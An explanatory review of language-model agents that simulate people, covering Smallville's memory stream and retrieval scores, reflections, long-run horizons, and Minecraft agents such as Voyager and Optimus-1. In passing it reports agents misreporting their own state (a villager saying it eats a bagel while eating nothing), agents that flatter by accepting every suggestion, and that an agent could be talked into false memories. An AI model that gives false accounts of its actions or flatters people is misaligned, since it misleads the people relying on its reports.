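# Simulating people with language-model agents: architecture, long runs and the evidence that performance lasts

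## What a simulated person is, and what counts as a long run

A simulated person is a computer program that acts out a character in a virtual world. A large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, generates what the character does and says next, based on a written description of the character. Researchers run groups of these programs for hours or weeks in an illustrated village or a game like Minecraft. Some want livelier game characters, some want to test a theory or policy on an artificial population before anyone tries it on a real one, and others hope to develop software that can work alongside people.

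Designers wanted to simulate people before language models existed, and for about four decades they mostly wrote their characters' behaviour by hand, as rules for what to do when the player comes near or the shop closes. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody can write a rule for everything that might happen in an open world. Programs that learn by trial and error have reached superhuman play at StarCraft and Dota 2, but they learn by trying to win, and village life has no equivalent goal. Park and colleagues used a language model because its training text already contains a great deal of human behaviour. They filled a small virtual town, Smallville, with 25 characters. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) credits Smallville with starting the field.

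### From language model to agent

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It can't carry out an action, such as opening a door, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. An engineer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code a harness and describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness describes the situation in a prompt (the text sent to the model), extracts an action from the reply, carries it out, observes the result and repeats the process without a person stepping in. *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (Chen, Badshah and colleagues, 2025) divides the same loop into perception, reasoning, execution, communication and feedback.

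In Emergence World, a simulated town that Akkil and colleagues built, for example, the harness assembles a new prompt at the start of every turn. The prompt contains the time and weather, the other residents' locations, and the character's profession, traits, relationships, stored memories and needs, which are scored from 0 to 100. One need is energy, and an agent dies if its energy reaches zero. The model acts by naming a tool (walk to a place, send a message, punch a neighbour), which the harness then runs. If the model ends its turn with prose instead, the harness discards it without showing it to the other residents.

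Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can take in at one call. The record of a character's life soon outgrew the window of the 2023 ChatGPT model behind Smallville, so the program has to keep the record outside the model and choose what goes into each prompt. In an example from Park and colleagues, a model given only a character's background and the time of day has Klaus, a college student, eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one o'clock, though each answer is sensible by itself. To prevent this, they had the model write a plan for Klaus's day and stored it with his memories.

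Putting a summary of everything in the prompt didn't work well either. When Park and colleagues tried that with Isabella, who works in the café, and asked what she was passionate about, she talked vaguely about collaborations and a clean café. They also warn that a complete record can distract the model even if it fits in the prompt. A bigger context window makes more room for the record, but it isn't obvious that it reduces the distraction.

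A character's persona is its written description. In Smallville, John Lin's persona is one paragraph. He runs the pharmacy and loves to help people, his wife Mei teaches at the college, his son Eddy studies music theory, and he thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The program splits the paragraph at the semicolons and stores the pieces as John's first memories. The persona is therefore a starting point, and Park and colleagues expect a character's summary and behaviour to change as new memories accumulate.

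Emergence World, by contrast, puts the description of the agent's role into the prompt word for word on every turn, so an agent with the role of "risk researcher" gets the same instruction to wager its resources on day 15 as on day 1. Because of this repetition, it is less impressive when an agent stays in character.

Instead of writing personas themselves, some designers take them from Wikipedia, social media and novels, and others have a language model write them, according to *From Individual to Society*, a survey of the field by Mou, Ding and colleagues (2024). Using a language model makes it easy to produce varied personas, but Mou, Ding and colleagues add that a human should check their quality.

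### One step of one agent

At 4:56 p.m. on 13 February, John Lin is home early from work. The Smallville server determines which people and objects are within his range of vision, including Eddy, who is out for a short walk. The harness records Eddy's walk in John's memory as an observation. Most observations don't change what an agent does. For example, a painter at an easel will "see" the easel and carry on painting.

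To find out whether Eddy's walk matters to John, the harness searches John's memory twice, once for his relationship with Eddy and once for anything relevant to the walk. It condenses the results: Eddy is John's son, he is composing a piece for a class, and he likes to walk in the garden when he is thinking about music. The main prompt then contains a paragraph on who John is, followed by the time, what John is doing, the observation and the condensed memories. It ends with the question of whether John should react and how.

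The model outputs a suggestion that John ask about the composition. The harness has the model rewrite John's plan for the day from 4:56 onward, then makes one more call to generate the wording of his question. Eddy's harness treats the question as a new event and searches Eddy's memory, and Eddy answers that the walks clear his head and give him ideas. The two continue this way until one of them ends the conversation.

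So one question from father to son takes several calls to the model, which helps to explain why simulating two days in the lives of 25 characters cost Park and colleagues thousands of dollars. They call verbs like "see" and "decide" shorthand, and compare their agents to animated Disney characters, which can seem alive without having any agency.

### Three uses, and a test for each

The oldest use of simulated people is as believable characters, and this is what Smallville was for. Park and colleagues had people rank the agents' answers by how believable they were. That is the right measure for a game or a training exercise, because the character only has to convince its audience and doesn't have to match a real person.

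A simulated person that stands in for a human research subject has to answer as the people it represents would. In their literature survey, Mou and colleagues explain that questionnaires and experiments on people give authentic data but are expensive, hard to scale and sometimes ethically risky. A researcher could instead tell a model that it is a 29-year-old engineer, add sex and race, and ask it the questions. Mou and colleagues say that such agents can accurately reproduce the answers of the corresponding people "in appropriate settings", a property that researchers call algorithmic fidelity. The only way to find out whether a setting is appropriate is to ask real people the same questions and compare the answers, and a panel of judges who find the engineer convincing can't replace that comparison.

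Park and colleagues warn that models may portray marginalised groups badly because there is less data about them, and those are often the people a social scientist most needs to hear from. Mou and colleagues observe that as simulations grow from one person to a whole society, they tend to model each individual more coarsely. If so, good results for single respondents are weak evidence about a simulated town.

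*Project Sid* (2024), a technical report from the developer Altera, proposes a third use for agents, as autonomous partners that live and work among people. Van Duijn and colleagues separate agents that assist their users from agents that interact with one another, and Altera wants the same agents to do both. A partner has to get things done in real time, and its reports have to be true. *Project Sid* gives the example of a virtual villager who, when asked what it is eating, may answer "a bagel" while eating nothing. This answer is fine in a game, and a judge of believability would probably accept it, but a partner that gave it would be misinforming the people it works with. The answer also goes into later prompts, which leads the agent to conclude that it no longer needs to look for food.

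### What "sustained performance" can mean

The claim that simulated people keep performing over a long run can mean that the agents continue to make progress, that they remain the same characters, or that they go on behaving like real people. These meanings are easy to confuse, and an invented case shows why they should be kept separate.

Suppose a researcher gives an agent the persona of Marta, a retired ferry pilot who is tight with money and short with strangers, and runs it in a Minecraft village for three weeks. In the third week the agent is still making things it couldn't make in the first, including iron tools and a stretch of railway, so the claim about progress holds. But it no longer keeps to its persona. When asked who it is, it describes a community organiser who loves bringing people together, and it gives its tools to anybody who asks. It also behaves as hardly any person would,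 whatever their job had been. It works through every night, thanks the neighbour who burned down its shed, and drops whatever it is doing as soon as someone suggests something else.

The opposite failure is also possible. Marta could be as stingy and curt on day 21 as on day 1, but have spent nineteen of those days hitting the same tree.

The claims can conflict. Real people change, and some ferry pilots would soften after three weeks among new neighbours. If Marta never changed at all, that might please a game designer, who needs the character to stay the same, but worry a social scientist, who needs her to change about as much as a person would. Someone who wants a partner for building the railway may not care much whether she changes.

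Minecraft is popular in this research partly because it makes progress easy to count. Players dig up materials and turn them into tools and buildings in an open world with no set path. There are about 1,000 distinct items, and many depend on others. For example, a player needs an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds, a furnace to smelt the iron for that pickaxe, and a stone pickaxe to mine the iron. The number of different items an agent has obtained is therefore a fair measure of its progress, and counting them requires no judge. Many agents can also play at once, and human players can join them, though *Project Sid* reports that runs with over 1,000 agents overloaded the server and left some agents unresponsive. The item count doesn't help test the other two claims, and Marta would score well on it.

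### Why horizons are hard to compare

A horizon is the length of a run or task, and researchers state it in at least four units. They may count steps, which are actions or calls to the model. They may also use game time, which passes inside the simulated world, or clock time, which passes for the researcher. For single tasks, some use the working time a skilled human would need. This last unit measures the size of the task more than the agent's endurance, because a model might finish in ten minutes what takes a programmer a day.

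The ratio of game time to clock time varies between simulations. The 50-agent runs in *Project Sid* lasted a little over four hours and covered 12 game days, or one every 20 minutes. In Smallville, two game days took several real days to compute. The *Project Sid* runs were therefore six times as long in game time, but the Smallville run was much longer in clock time.

Counting steps doesn't settle which runs are long. In the 20-minute experiments of *Project Sid*, each agent wrote itself a new social goal every 5 to 10 seconds, or 120 to 240 goals per run. In one of the Emergence World towns, two agents took 8,168 actions between them in 15 days, or about 270 each per day. Goals and actions are only roughly comparable, but 20 minutes in *Project Sid* may involve nearly as many decisions per agent as a day in Emergence World. *Project Sid* also describes a direct comparison with Voyager,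 an earlier Minecraft agent, as hard, partly because Voyager's developers measured progress by prompt iterations and not by time.

The table gives the main runs as each project's own paper reports them.

| Simulation | Agents | Duration | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | 25 | 2 days | Game time (several days of clock time) |
| Project Sid, social relationships | 50 | Over 4 hours | Clock time (12 game days) |
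| Project Sid, division of labour | 30 | 20 minutes | Clock time |
| Project Sid, spread of ideas and religion | 500 | At least 2 hours | Clock time |
| Emergence World | 10 in each of 5 towns | 15 days | Clock time, apparently the same as game time |

No run in the table has both hundreds of agents and weeks of time. Altera went for numbers and Akkil and colleagues for duration.

Akkil and colleagues publish a comparison of the three projects, which readers should treat with some care. It omits the number of agents, the only respect in which their own towns are the smallest. It lists "1–7" simulated days for Smallville, where Park and colleagues report two. The four hours it lists for Project Sid is correct for the longest runs, but the results on the division of labour and taxation come from 20-minute runs. It also describes Project Sid's government only as "soft norms", although the agents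 in the taxation runs lived under a written tax law and voted to amend it.

The paper calls its study's 15 days "real-time" in one place and "simulated time" in another. Both can be true if the town's clock runs at ordinary speed, which it probably does, since the town follows New York's time zone and weather.

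## Giving an agent a memory

Life in a simulated town produces a lot of text. In *MemArena* (2026), a test for personal assistants, simulated people talk to one another and to an assistant. Each person takes in about 24,100 tokens (words or parts of words) a day. At that rate, 15 days come to roughly 360,000 tokens.

Park and colleagues' method for choosing which memories go into a Smallville agent's prompt is still in use. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026), for example, also has a language model score each memory's importance and picks memories with a weighted formula.

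### The memory stream and the retrieval score

Smallville's memory stream is a list of short sentences in plain language. Each entry includes the times when the harness created it and last retrieved it. Isabella's stream might record that she is setting out the pastries, that Maria is studying for a chemistry test over coffee, and that the refrigerator is empty. The harness keeps every entry, so before each decision it must select which ones to use. It turns the current situation into a query and gives every entry three scores.

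Recency is 0.995 to the power of *h*, where *h* is the number of game hours since the harness last retrieved the entry. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the entry is new. The rating prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as a 10, and the model rates cleaning a room at 2 and asking a crush out at 8. For relevance, the harness converts the entry and the query into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. It then calculates their cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction.

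Because these scores have different ranges, the harness rescales each of them so that the lowest value in the stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then adds them up:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights (the αs) to 1. The harness puts the highest-scoring entries into the prompt until the space runs out.

Suppose that on day 15 a visitor asks Marta, the invented ferry pilot, whether she trusts Tomas, the neighbour who burned down her shed. The oldest entry in her stream has not been accessed for 15 days. Her importance ratings range from 1 to 10, and similarity to the question ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Each cell below gives the raw value, then the rescaled one.

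| Memory | Last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas burned down the shed | 10 days ago | 0.30 → 0.16 | 9 → 0.89 | 0.7 → 0.75 | 1.80 |
| Tomas said good morning | 1 hour ago | 0.995 → 0.99 | 2 → 0.11 | 0.6 → 0.63 | 1.73 |
| Marta mended a net | 1 day ago | 0.89 → 0.86 | 2 → 0.11 | 0.2 → 0.13 | 1.10 |

The fire memory scores only slightly higher than the greeting. Raw recency falls to 0.89 after one game day, 0.30 after ten and 0.16 after fifteen, halving about every six days. If the agent had not retrieved the fire memory since day 0, its rescaled recency would be 0, its total would drop to 1.64, and the greeting would score higher.

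An old but important fact therefore doesn't fade completely, because its importance rating never decays and age can lower its score by at most one point out of three. The bigger danger is that newer entries crowd it out. A prompt has room for many entries, so a single greeting won't push out the fire, but Tomas says good morning every day, and by the third week there may be a hundred newer entries about him that are nearly as relevant. Retrieving the memory of the fire resets its age, so facts that are retrieved often stay near the top, while a promise due in three weeks drops down the ranking if nobody mentions it in the meantime.

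The rescaling also makes the balance between recency and the other two scores depend on the length of the run, even if the weights stay the same. In a two-day run, the oldest untouched entry has a raw recency of 0.79, which the harness rescales to 0. An entry from yesterday then gets a recency score of 0.47, compared with 0.86 in a 15-day run. Settings that work well over two days may therefore not suit a run of several weeks.

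### Reflections and plans

Retrieval alone gives shallow answers. Park and colleagues asked an agent named Klaus which of his acquaintances he would like to spend an hour with. When he had only raw observations to draw on, he chose Wolfgang, a college dorm neighbour he had met more often than anyone else, but only in passing. When he also had reflections, he chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

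The harness starts a reflection when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150. Reaching that total takes more than 75 events as minor as cleaning a room, or 19 as important as asking out a crush. Agents in Smallville reflected two or three times a day. The harness gives the model the 100 latest entries and prompts it for the three most salient high-level questions that could be answered from them, such as what topic Klaus is passionate about. It then retrieves the entries that match each question and prompts the model for five insights, with the numbers of the entries that support them. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15". The harness stores each insight as a new entry with pointers to its evidence, and later reflections can build on it.

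The reflections don't always get used, though. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which rates several memory designs, notes that retrieval in this design returns mainly raw observations and, less often, reflections. A builder who relies on reflections should check whether they reach the prompt.

Plans go into the same stream, each with a place, a starting time and a duration. The harness gives the model a summary of the character and of the previous day, and the model outlines the new day in five to eight parts. It then divides these into hours, and the hours into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. Eddy's afternoon of composing, for example, includes a snack at 4:00, a short walk at 4:05 and some tidying at 4:50. Because plans are stored with the other memories, the harness can retrieve what an agent meant to do alongside what has happened.

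### How believable the agents were

To test the architecture, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents at the end of two game days, using 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. One was "Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?" The full architecture and three ablated versions, with progressively less access to the memory stream, answered each question. For a human comparison, one online worker per agent watched a replay of that agent's life and wrote answers in its voice.

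One hundred other people then ranked the five sets of answers by believability. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Xbox Live uses to rank players.

| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Human workers | 22.95 |
| No reflections, plans or observations | 21.21 |

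All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the workers and the version with no memory. Removing observations caused the largest drop, 4.43 points. The versions remove the parts cumulatively, so the table doesn't show how much planning adds when reflection is still in place. All versions drew on memories from the same full-architecture run. Park and colleagues think this makes the differences conservative, since an agent without reflections would have lived through a different and probably less coherent two days.

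They also put the gap between the top and bottom versions at about eight standard deviations. These are standard deviations of the rating itself, which shrink as more judges vote, so the figure shows that the order is secure but gives little indication of how much more believable the answers were. The comparison also doesn't show that the agents beat people in general, because the workers had no special skill at writing characters. Park and colleagues included them only to check for a basic level of competence.

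### What 25 agents remembered after two days

The interviews tested agents one at a time. To see whether memory could support a society, Park and colleagues began by planting news of Sam Moore's candidacy for mayor in Sam's memory and news of a Valentine's Day party in Isabella's. After two game days, eight of the 25 agents knew about the candidacy and 13 knew about the party. Park and colleagues searched the memory streams and found the conversation in which each of these agents had heard the news.

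Network density, the share of agent pairs who know of each other, rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 of the 300 pairs to about 222. Of the 453 answers about who knew whom, six (1.3%) were hallucinations.

Isabella invited 12 agents and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three gave a conflict as the reason, such as Rajiv, a painter busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested but had never planned to go that day, which suggests that the invitation failed to reach the planning prompt rather than that they chose not to attend. These figures come from a single run, so they show that news can spread this way but not how far it usually spreads.

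The most common errors involved memory. Rajiv said he hadn't been following the election, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Tom knew he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but wasn't sure there was a party, because the harness had retrieved the memory of the plan but not the one about the party. Agents rarely invented whole experiences, but they embellished. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which she and Sam had never discussed. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, a fact about the eighteenth-century economist that the language model had learned in training.

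More knowledge sometimes made behaviour worse. As agents learned about more places, some began going to the bar for lunch. Others walked into an occupied dorm bathroom, because dorm bathrooms usually hold several people and the description of this one didn't include its one-person limit.

The agents were also too polite. Mei would end a chat with her husband by saying it had been good talking to him "as always". Isabella almost never turned down a suggestion for her party, not even a Shakespeare reading or a networking event, and eventually claimed to be very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that the cause is instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests helpfully. A better retrieval formula wouldn't fix that, and a good memory may make it worse, because Isabella remembers every suggestion she accepts.

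### Logs, lookups and separate stores

Some designers have instead made memory simpler. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, put nine agents in a world where they could farm, trade or rob one another. Each agent's memory was a text log of the last 30 actions that involved it. With only this log, the agents moved from constant robbery to peace under a single ruler. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, take this as evidence that an action log is enough for a simple setting, and gave their own agents a record of the past ten rounds.

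In Hansen and colleagues' simulation, five agents earn energy by answering exam questions, spend it on every token they generate, and shut down when it runs out. When the researchers removed the agents' memory, the share of attempts at hard questions rose from 38.1% to 56.6% among agents that competed, and from 36.1% to 58.3% among agents that worked for the group. A short record of failures appears to be enough to make an agent cautious. But caution didn't clearly help. Four of the five competing agents earned more energy per unit spent without memory, although results varied a lot across the five runs in each setting.

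With a log, no ranking can go wrong, and a builder can read exactly what is in the agent's memory. But the log keeps only a fixed number of recent actions. Once 30 newer actions have filled Marta's log, the fire is no longer in it, however much it mattered.

A second alternative is to let the agent search its own memory. In Smallville, the harness retrieves memories before the model sees the prompt, so the model can't search for an entry the harness missed. *REMem* (2026) stores summaries and facts from past episodes in a linked index and gives the agent tools to search it by meaning, exact words or date. In *All-in-One Memory* (2026), the agent alternates between deciding whether to search again and deciding whether to note down what it found. With tools like these, Tom could have run a second search for the party itself.

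That only works if the agent notices that something is missing, and Rajiv had no reason to look because he believed he hadn't been following the election. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) addresses this with a second agent, which keeps a memory bank, watches the first agent at every step and decides whether to insert a reminder into its next prompt. This requires at least one extra model call per step.

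Emergence World divides the record into separate stores. One holds events, actions and conversations, which the platform records automatically and the agent has to query. Another is a diary that the agent writes and rereads. A third holds a history and a label, such as an alliance or a level of trust, for every other resident. Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent then doesn't have to work out its relationships from raw events each time. For Marta, an entry saying "Tomas: conflict" would remain however many good mornings followed, but it could also remain after a reconciliation if nothing updated it.

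*RELATE-Sim* (2025), which simulates couples, applies the same idea to personality. It loads a character's stable traits into one store before the run and collects experiences in another. In Smallville, by contrast, the pieces of John Lin's persona are ordinary entries that compete for retrieval with everything he has seen. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) points out that agents in games also need a separate store for skills.

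### Adding feelings

Smallville's formula also ignores whether a memory is pleasant. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, it treats criticism and praise alike if they are equally recent, relevant and important, whereas people tend to give bad experiences more weight than good ones. A case study in the same work tests a version that gives negative memories a higher importance score when the harness stores them.

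*Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also gives each agent a mood, stored as three numbers between −1 and 1 for how good, how energised and how in control the agent feels. The harness adjusts the numbers after each turn of a conversation and again during reflection, and they decay towards zero with a half-life of two hours. The harness also tags new memories with their emotional impact. Before the agent speaks, the harness finds an emotion word that people have rated close to the three numbers and adds a short description of the feeling to the prompt.

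Fu and colleagues ran 25 agents for 12 simulated hours and had three language models compare them with agents built on the original Smallville design. When the agents ran on GPT-5.2, scores for emotional continuity rose by 110% to 316%, depending on the judge, and believability rose by 35% to 85%. When they ran on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, continuity also rose, but believability fell by 7% to 26%. Fu and colleagues think the smaller model treats a description of its mood as an instruction to overact.

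Removing the link between mood and memory lowered the continuity score by 1.72 points out of 10, and using raw numbers instead of words in the prompt lowered it by 1.94. Both tests used only one model and one judge.

These numbers are weaker evidence for lasting feelings than they seem. The mood has a half-life of two hours, so only 1/64 of a morning's anger is left in it 12 hours later. For Marta to still resent Tomas next week, the tag on the memory has to bring the feeling back, and a 12-hour run can't show whether it does. Graduate-level linguists who scored part of the material largely agreed with the models' scores, but that doesn't show that real people's moods would have developed the same way.

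### People forget differently

An agent that stands in for a human subject needs a realistic memory, though a character can be believable without one. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. The tasks included repeating digits, retelling a story and finding a route on a memorised map. The models scored close to the maximum on all ten. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated sequences of up to twenty without error.

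Telling the models to act like people with limited memories made little difference on most tasks. Showing them five real participants' results helped, but only on the task those results came from. Actually restricting the model's memory worked better. Wang and colleagues had the model summarise the material in at most four slots, then removed the material and asked their questions with only the slots in the prompt. This brought the scores much closer to human ones, especially on short-term memory tasks like repeating digits.

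The models' mistakes still differed from people's. After getting one digit wrong, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time. The figure was 56% for models that had only been told about human limits, which tended to reproduce the whole sequence with a digit or two changed, and 94% for models with four slots, which tended to drop the end of the sequence.

Wang and colleagues also used the models to predict which of two texts human readers would remember better. The best model was right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

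These experiments cover minutes and don't involve a memory stream, but they suggest how an agent with one will differ from a person. The model can quote an entry almost perfectly, even weeks later, if the harness retrieves it, but otherwise it has nothing, not even the feeling of having once known it. Changing the decay factor changes which entries the harness retrieves, but it doesn't give the model partial memories of the rest.

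### Memory over weeks and months

Memory tests from 2026 cover much longer records than Smallville's two days, but most are for assistants that have to remember facts about a user. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tested four models and six memory systems on histories spanning a week, a month or a quarter, and penalized answers that relied on outdated facts. The models often reused such facts, and the memory systems helped only a little.

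Smallville's memory stream can produce the same mistake, because the harness adds entries without correcting old ones. If Sam dropped out of the race, the news that he was running would stay in everyone's memory. That older news might outrank the news of his withdrawal if the model had rated it as more important.

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) tests facts that change over conversations of about 165 and 600 turns. The paper's own system, StateMem, did significantly better than the strongest competing memory system. But on LongMemEval, an existing test, StateMem scored 0.656 with a DeepSeek model, while the same model scored 0.666 with the entire history in its context window. So if the entire history fits in the context window, even a good memory system may only lower costs.

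The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports a similar result from another test, in which putting recent history in the prompt beat several purpose-built memory systems. It also describes an experiment in which a model repeatedly condensed its memory into new text. The condensed memory helped at first, but it became less useful as the rewriting went on and eventually did worse than no memory at all. Reflection condenses memory in the same way, and reflecting on reflections condenses it again. Smallville also keeps the original observations, which should limit the damage, but its run of two game days was too short to test this.

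### Finding a memory fault in the logs

Most memory faults look alike from the outside, because the agent is wrong about its own past. A builder can tell them apart if the harness saves every finished prompt, along with the retrieved entries and their three scores. The builder can then check whether a given fact is in the store, whether it reached the prompt and whether the reply used it.

| What the agent does | What the log shows | Fault |
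|---|---|---|
| Denies something it witnessed | The entry exists but isn't in the prompt | Retrieval |
| Knows a detail but not the event it belongs to | One of two related entries is in the prompt | Partial retrieval |
| Ignores a fact it was told | The entry is in the prompt, but the action contradicts it | Use of the memory |
| Acts on old news | Two entries conflict, and the older one scores higher | No updating |
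| Repeats a finished task, such as lunch | The plan or the finished action is missing from the prompt | Retrieval or storage |
| Adds a detail nobody told it | No entry supports the detail | Embellishment |

Embellishments need to be caught quickly because the harness stores conversations. Once Isabella has told a customer about Sam's invented announcement, both have an entry that mentions it, and the next check will find an entry that appears to support it. The builder therefore has to trace a claim back to the first entry that contains it. Park and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately talk an agent into remembering an event that never happened.

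Other signs of trouble appear only over many calls. If the same few entries come up for every question, the builder should check whether high importance ratings keep bringing them back and each retrieval makes them count as recent again. If an agent's view of itself changes without any event to explain it, the builder should check the pointers under its reflections. They should lead back to things the agent saw or did, and a chain that passes through several reflections and ends at a single greeting is a bad sign.

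## Planning and acting in Minecraft

An agent needs more than a good memory to build a railway in Minecraft. Marta, the invented ferry pilot, needs iron and sticks to make rails, and if she skips a step in getting them, the next step fails. Conversation has no such check, so Minecraft is a fairly quick way to test whether an agent can carry out a plan as well as describe one.

### Code or keyboard and mouse

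The developer of a Minecraft agent first has to decide what the model's output will control. *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham et al., 2025) describes several levels of control. At the lowest, the model picks actions like "jump", "look up" or "use", which are close to a player's keyboard and mouse inputs. One level up, the model writes programs that use Mineflayer, a JavaScript library for controlling a character. One Mineflayer module walks the character to any set of coordinates.

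White and colleagues built MINDcraft, a platform for Minecraft agents with 47 ready-made commands that are higher-level than Mineflayer code. To give four oak logs to a player named Randy, a Mineflayer program has to find him, travel to him, locate the logs in the inventory and drop them. In MINDcraft, the model outputs one command with the player's name, the item and the number.

Acting through code lets a general-purpose language model play without extra training, and one short program can cover minutes of play. But it also removes much of the game's difficulty. The interface lists nearby blocks as text, so the agent doesn't have to recognise a tree or aim at it. When White and colleagues tried adding images, they saw no dramatic change in performance, though they didn't test this rigorously.

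A code interface can also reveal things that a human player couldn't know, such as the location of hidden diamonds. *MineNPC-Task* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use Mineflayer, therefore forbids them from using administrator commands, inspecting the whole map, or scanning beyond the part of the world that the game has loaded.

An agent that uses a keyboard and mouse has to do all of this itself. The model in *GROW* (2026), for example, receives only images of 640 by 360 pixels, so it gets no coordinates and has to read its health and hunger off the screen. The agent in *HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) chooses an action 20 times a second.

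Mouse movements are ambiguous in Minecraft because they turn the character's head in the open world but move a cursor in the crafting menu. Tang and colleagues gave their model separate symbols for the two kinds of movement and a few separate internal settings for the two situations. Together, these changes raised its success rate on short tasks from 41.1% to 80.7%.

Such control also takes special training. According to *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026), earlier agents that solved long Minecraft tasks needed hand-designed rewards, recordings of expert play, or both.

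A code interface is enough to test whether agents can plan, trade or divide up work. Keyboard and mouse control is better for comparing an agent's play with a person's, and it may be the only option outside Minecraft, since most games don't offer a code interface. Scores from agents that use different interfaces shouldn't go in the same ranking.

### How Voyager built up its skills

Voyager, the best-known Minecraft agent that writes code, explores the game without human help. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built it on OpenAI's GPT-4 and never retrained the model, so everything the agent learns is in the text and code that the harness stores.

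The first part is an automatic curriculum, which sets the agent's next task. The harness prompts GPT-4 with the overall goal of discovering as many diverse things as possible and an instruction that the next task shouldn't be too hard. The prompt also lists the agent's inventory, equipment, health, hunger and position, the time, the surrounding terrain, and the tasks the agent has completed or failed. An agent that starts in a desert may therefore get the task of collecting sand and cactus before any task involving iron. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, adds background by generating questions about the situation and answering them.

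GPT-4 then writes a program for the task. If the program works, the harness saves it in the skill library with a short description and an embedding of that description. For a new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for how to do it. The harness searches the library using this suggestion and the latest feedback from the game, and puts the five most relevant programs into the prompt. GPT-4 can call these programs in the new one, so a program for crafting a stone shovel can become one line in a longer program.

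Unlike Smallville's memory stream, which records what has happened to an agent, Voyager's library records how to do things. Its search has no term for recency, which makes sense because a method for smelting iron is just as useful a week after the agent last needed it.

First attempts often fail, so the third part is a loop of corrections. The next prompt includes feedback from the game, which may be that the agent can't make an iron chestplate because it needs seven more ingots. It also includes any programming errors. In one example, GPT-4 wrote code to craft an "acacia axe", which caused an error because no such item existed. The next version made a wooden axe from acacia planks.

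A separate call to GPT-4 uses the task and the agent's current state to check whether the program succeeded. If the program failed, GPT-4 suggests what to change. The harness saves a program only after it passes this check. If the agent is still stuck after four rounds, the curriculum moves on to another task and can return to this one later.

### What Voyager's tests found

Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents that Wang and colleagues compared it with. The table shows the average number of rounds it took to reach each level of tool, counting only the successful runs out of three.

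| Agent | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct and Reflexion | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Voyager without its skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run) |

Wang and colleagues report that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than the earlier agents, a figure that comes from dividing AutoGPT's 92 rounds by Voyager's six. But AutoGPT's result varied by 72 rounds either way, so the exact multiple is unreliable. The three rival systems were also designed for text tasks, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them because no language-model agent worked in Minecraft without modification.

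The ablations are more informative because they compare Voyager with altered versions of itself. When the researchers replaced the curriculum with random tasks, the agent found 93% fewer items. Without the check on whether a task was done, it found 73% fewer. Without the skill library, it kept up at first but tended to level off later in the run, which is the stage that matters most for long runs.

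Voyager also started in a new world with an empty inventory and had to obtain a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. It succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without its library, it succeeded in 11 of 12 but took 26 to 36 rounds. For single tasks of this size, the library mostly saved time. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own and succeeded in four when it could use Voyager's library.

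Voyager's mistakes came from GPT-4, the model it relied on. The curriculum sometimes proposed crafting a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game, and GPT-4 tended to use cobblestone as fuel, though cobblestone doesn't burn. The success check once failed to recognise that a piece of spider string meant the agent had beaten a spider. Missing a success only wastes a few rounds. Wrongly reporting one would be worse, because a program that doesn't work would enter the library and later programs could call it.

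Voyager also had no visual input. When it built a house or a portal, people had to look at the structure and tell it which parts were wrong, or break the job into smaller steps.

### Remembering failures, and needing to eat

Voyager saves only programs that have worked, while *Optimus-1* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) also stores failures. Its agent plays with keyboard and mouse, using one model to plan and another to carry out each step. While the agent works on a task, the harness saves selected game images along with the plan and the surroundings. At regular intervals, the planning model compares the current situation with similar past cases and decides whether the step is finished, should continue or needs a new plan.

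Stored failures helped Optimus-1 almost as much as stored successes. On tasks that involved making iron items, it succeeded 36.3% of the time with no past cases, 47.0% with successes only, 45.5% with failures only and 53.3% with both. It also has a graph of which materials make which items, so it can look up the order of the steps. Removing the graph hurt performance more than removing the past cases.

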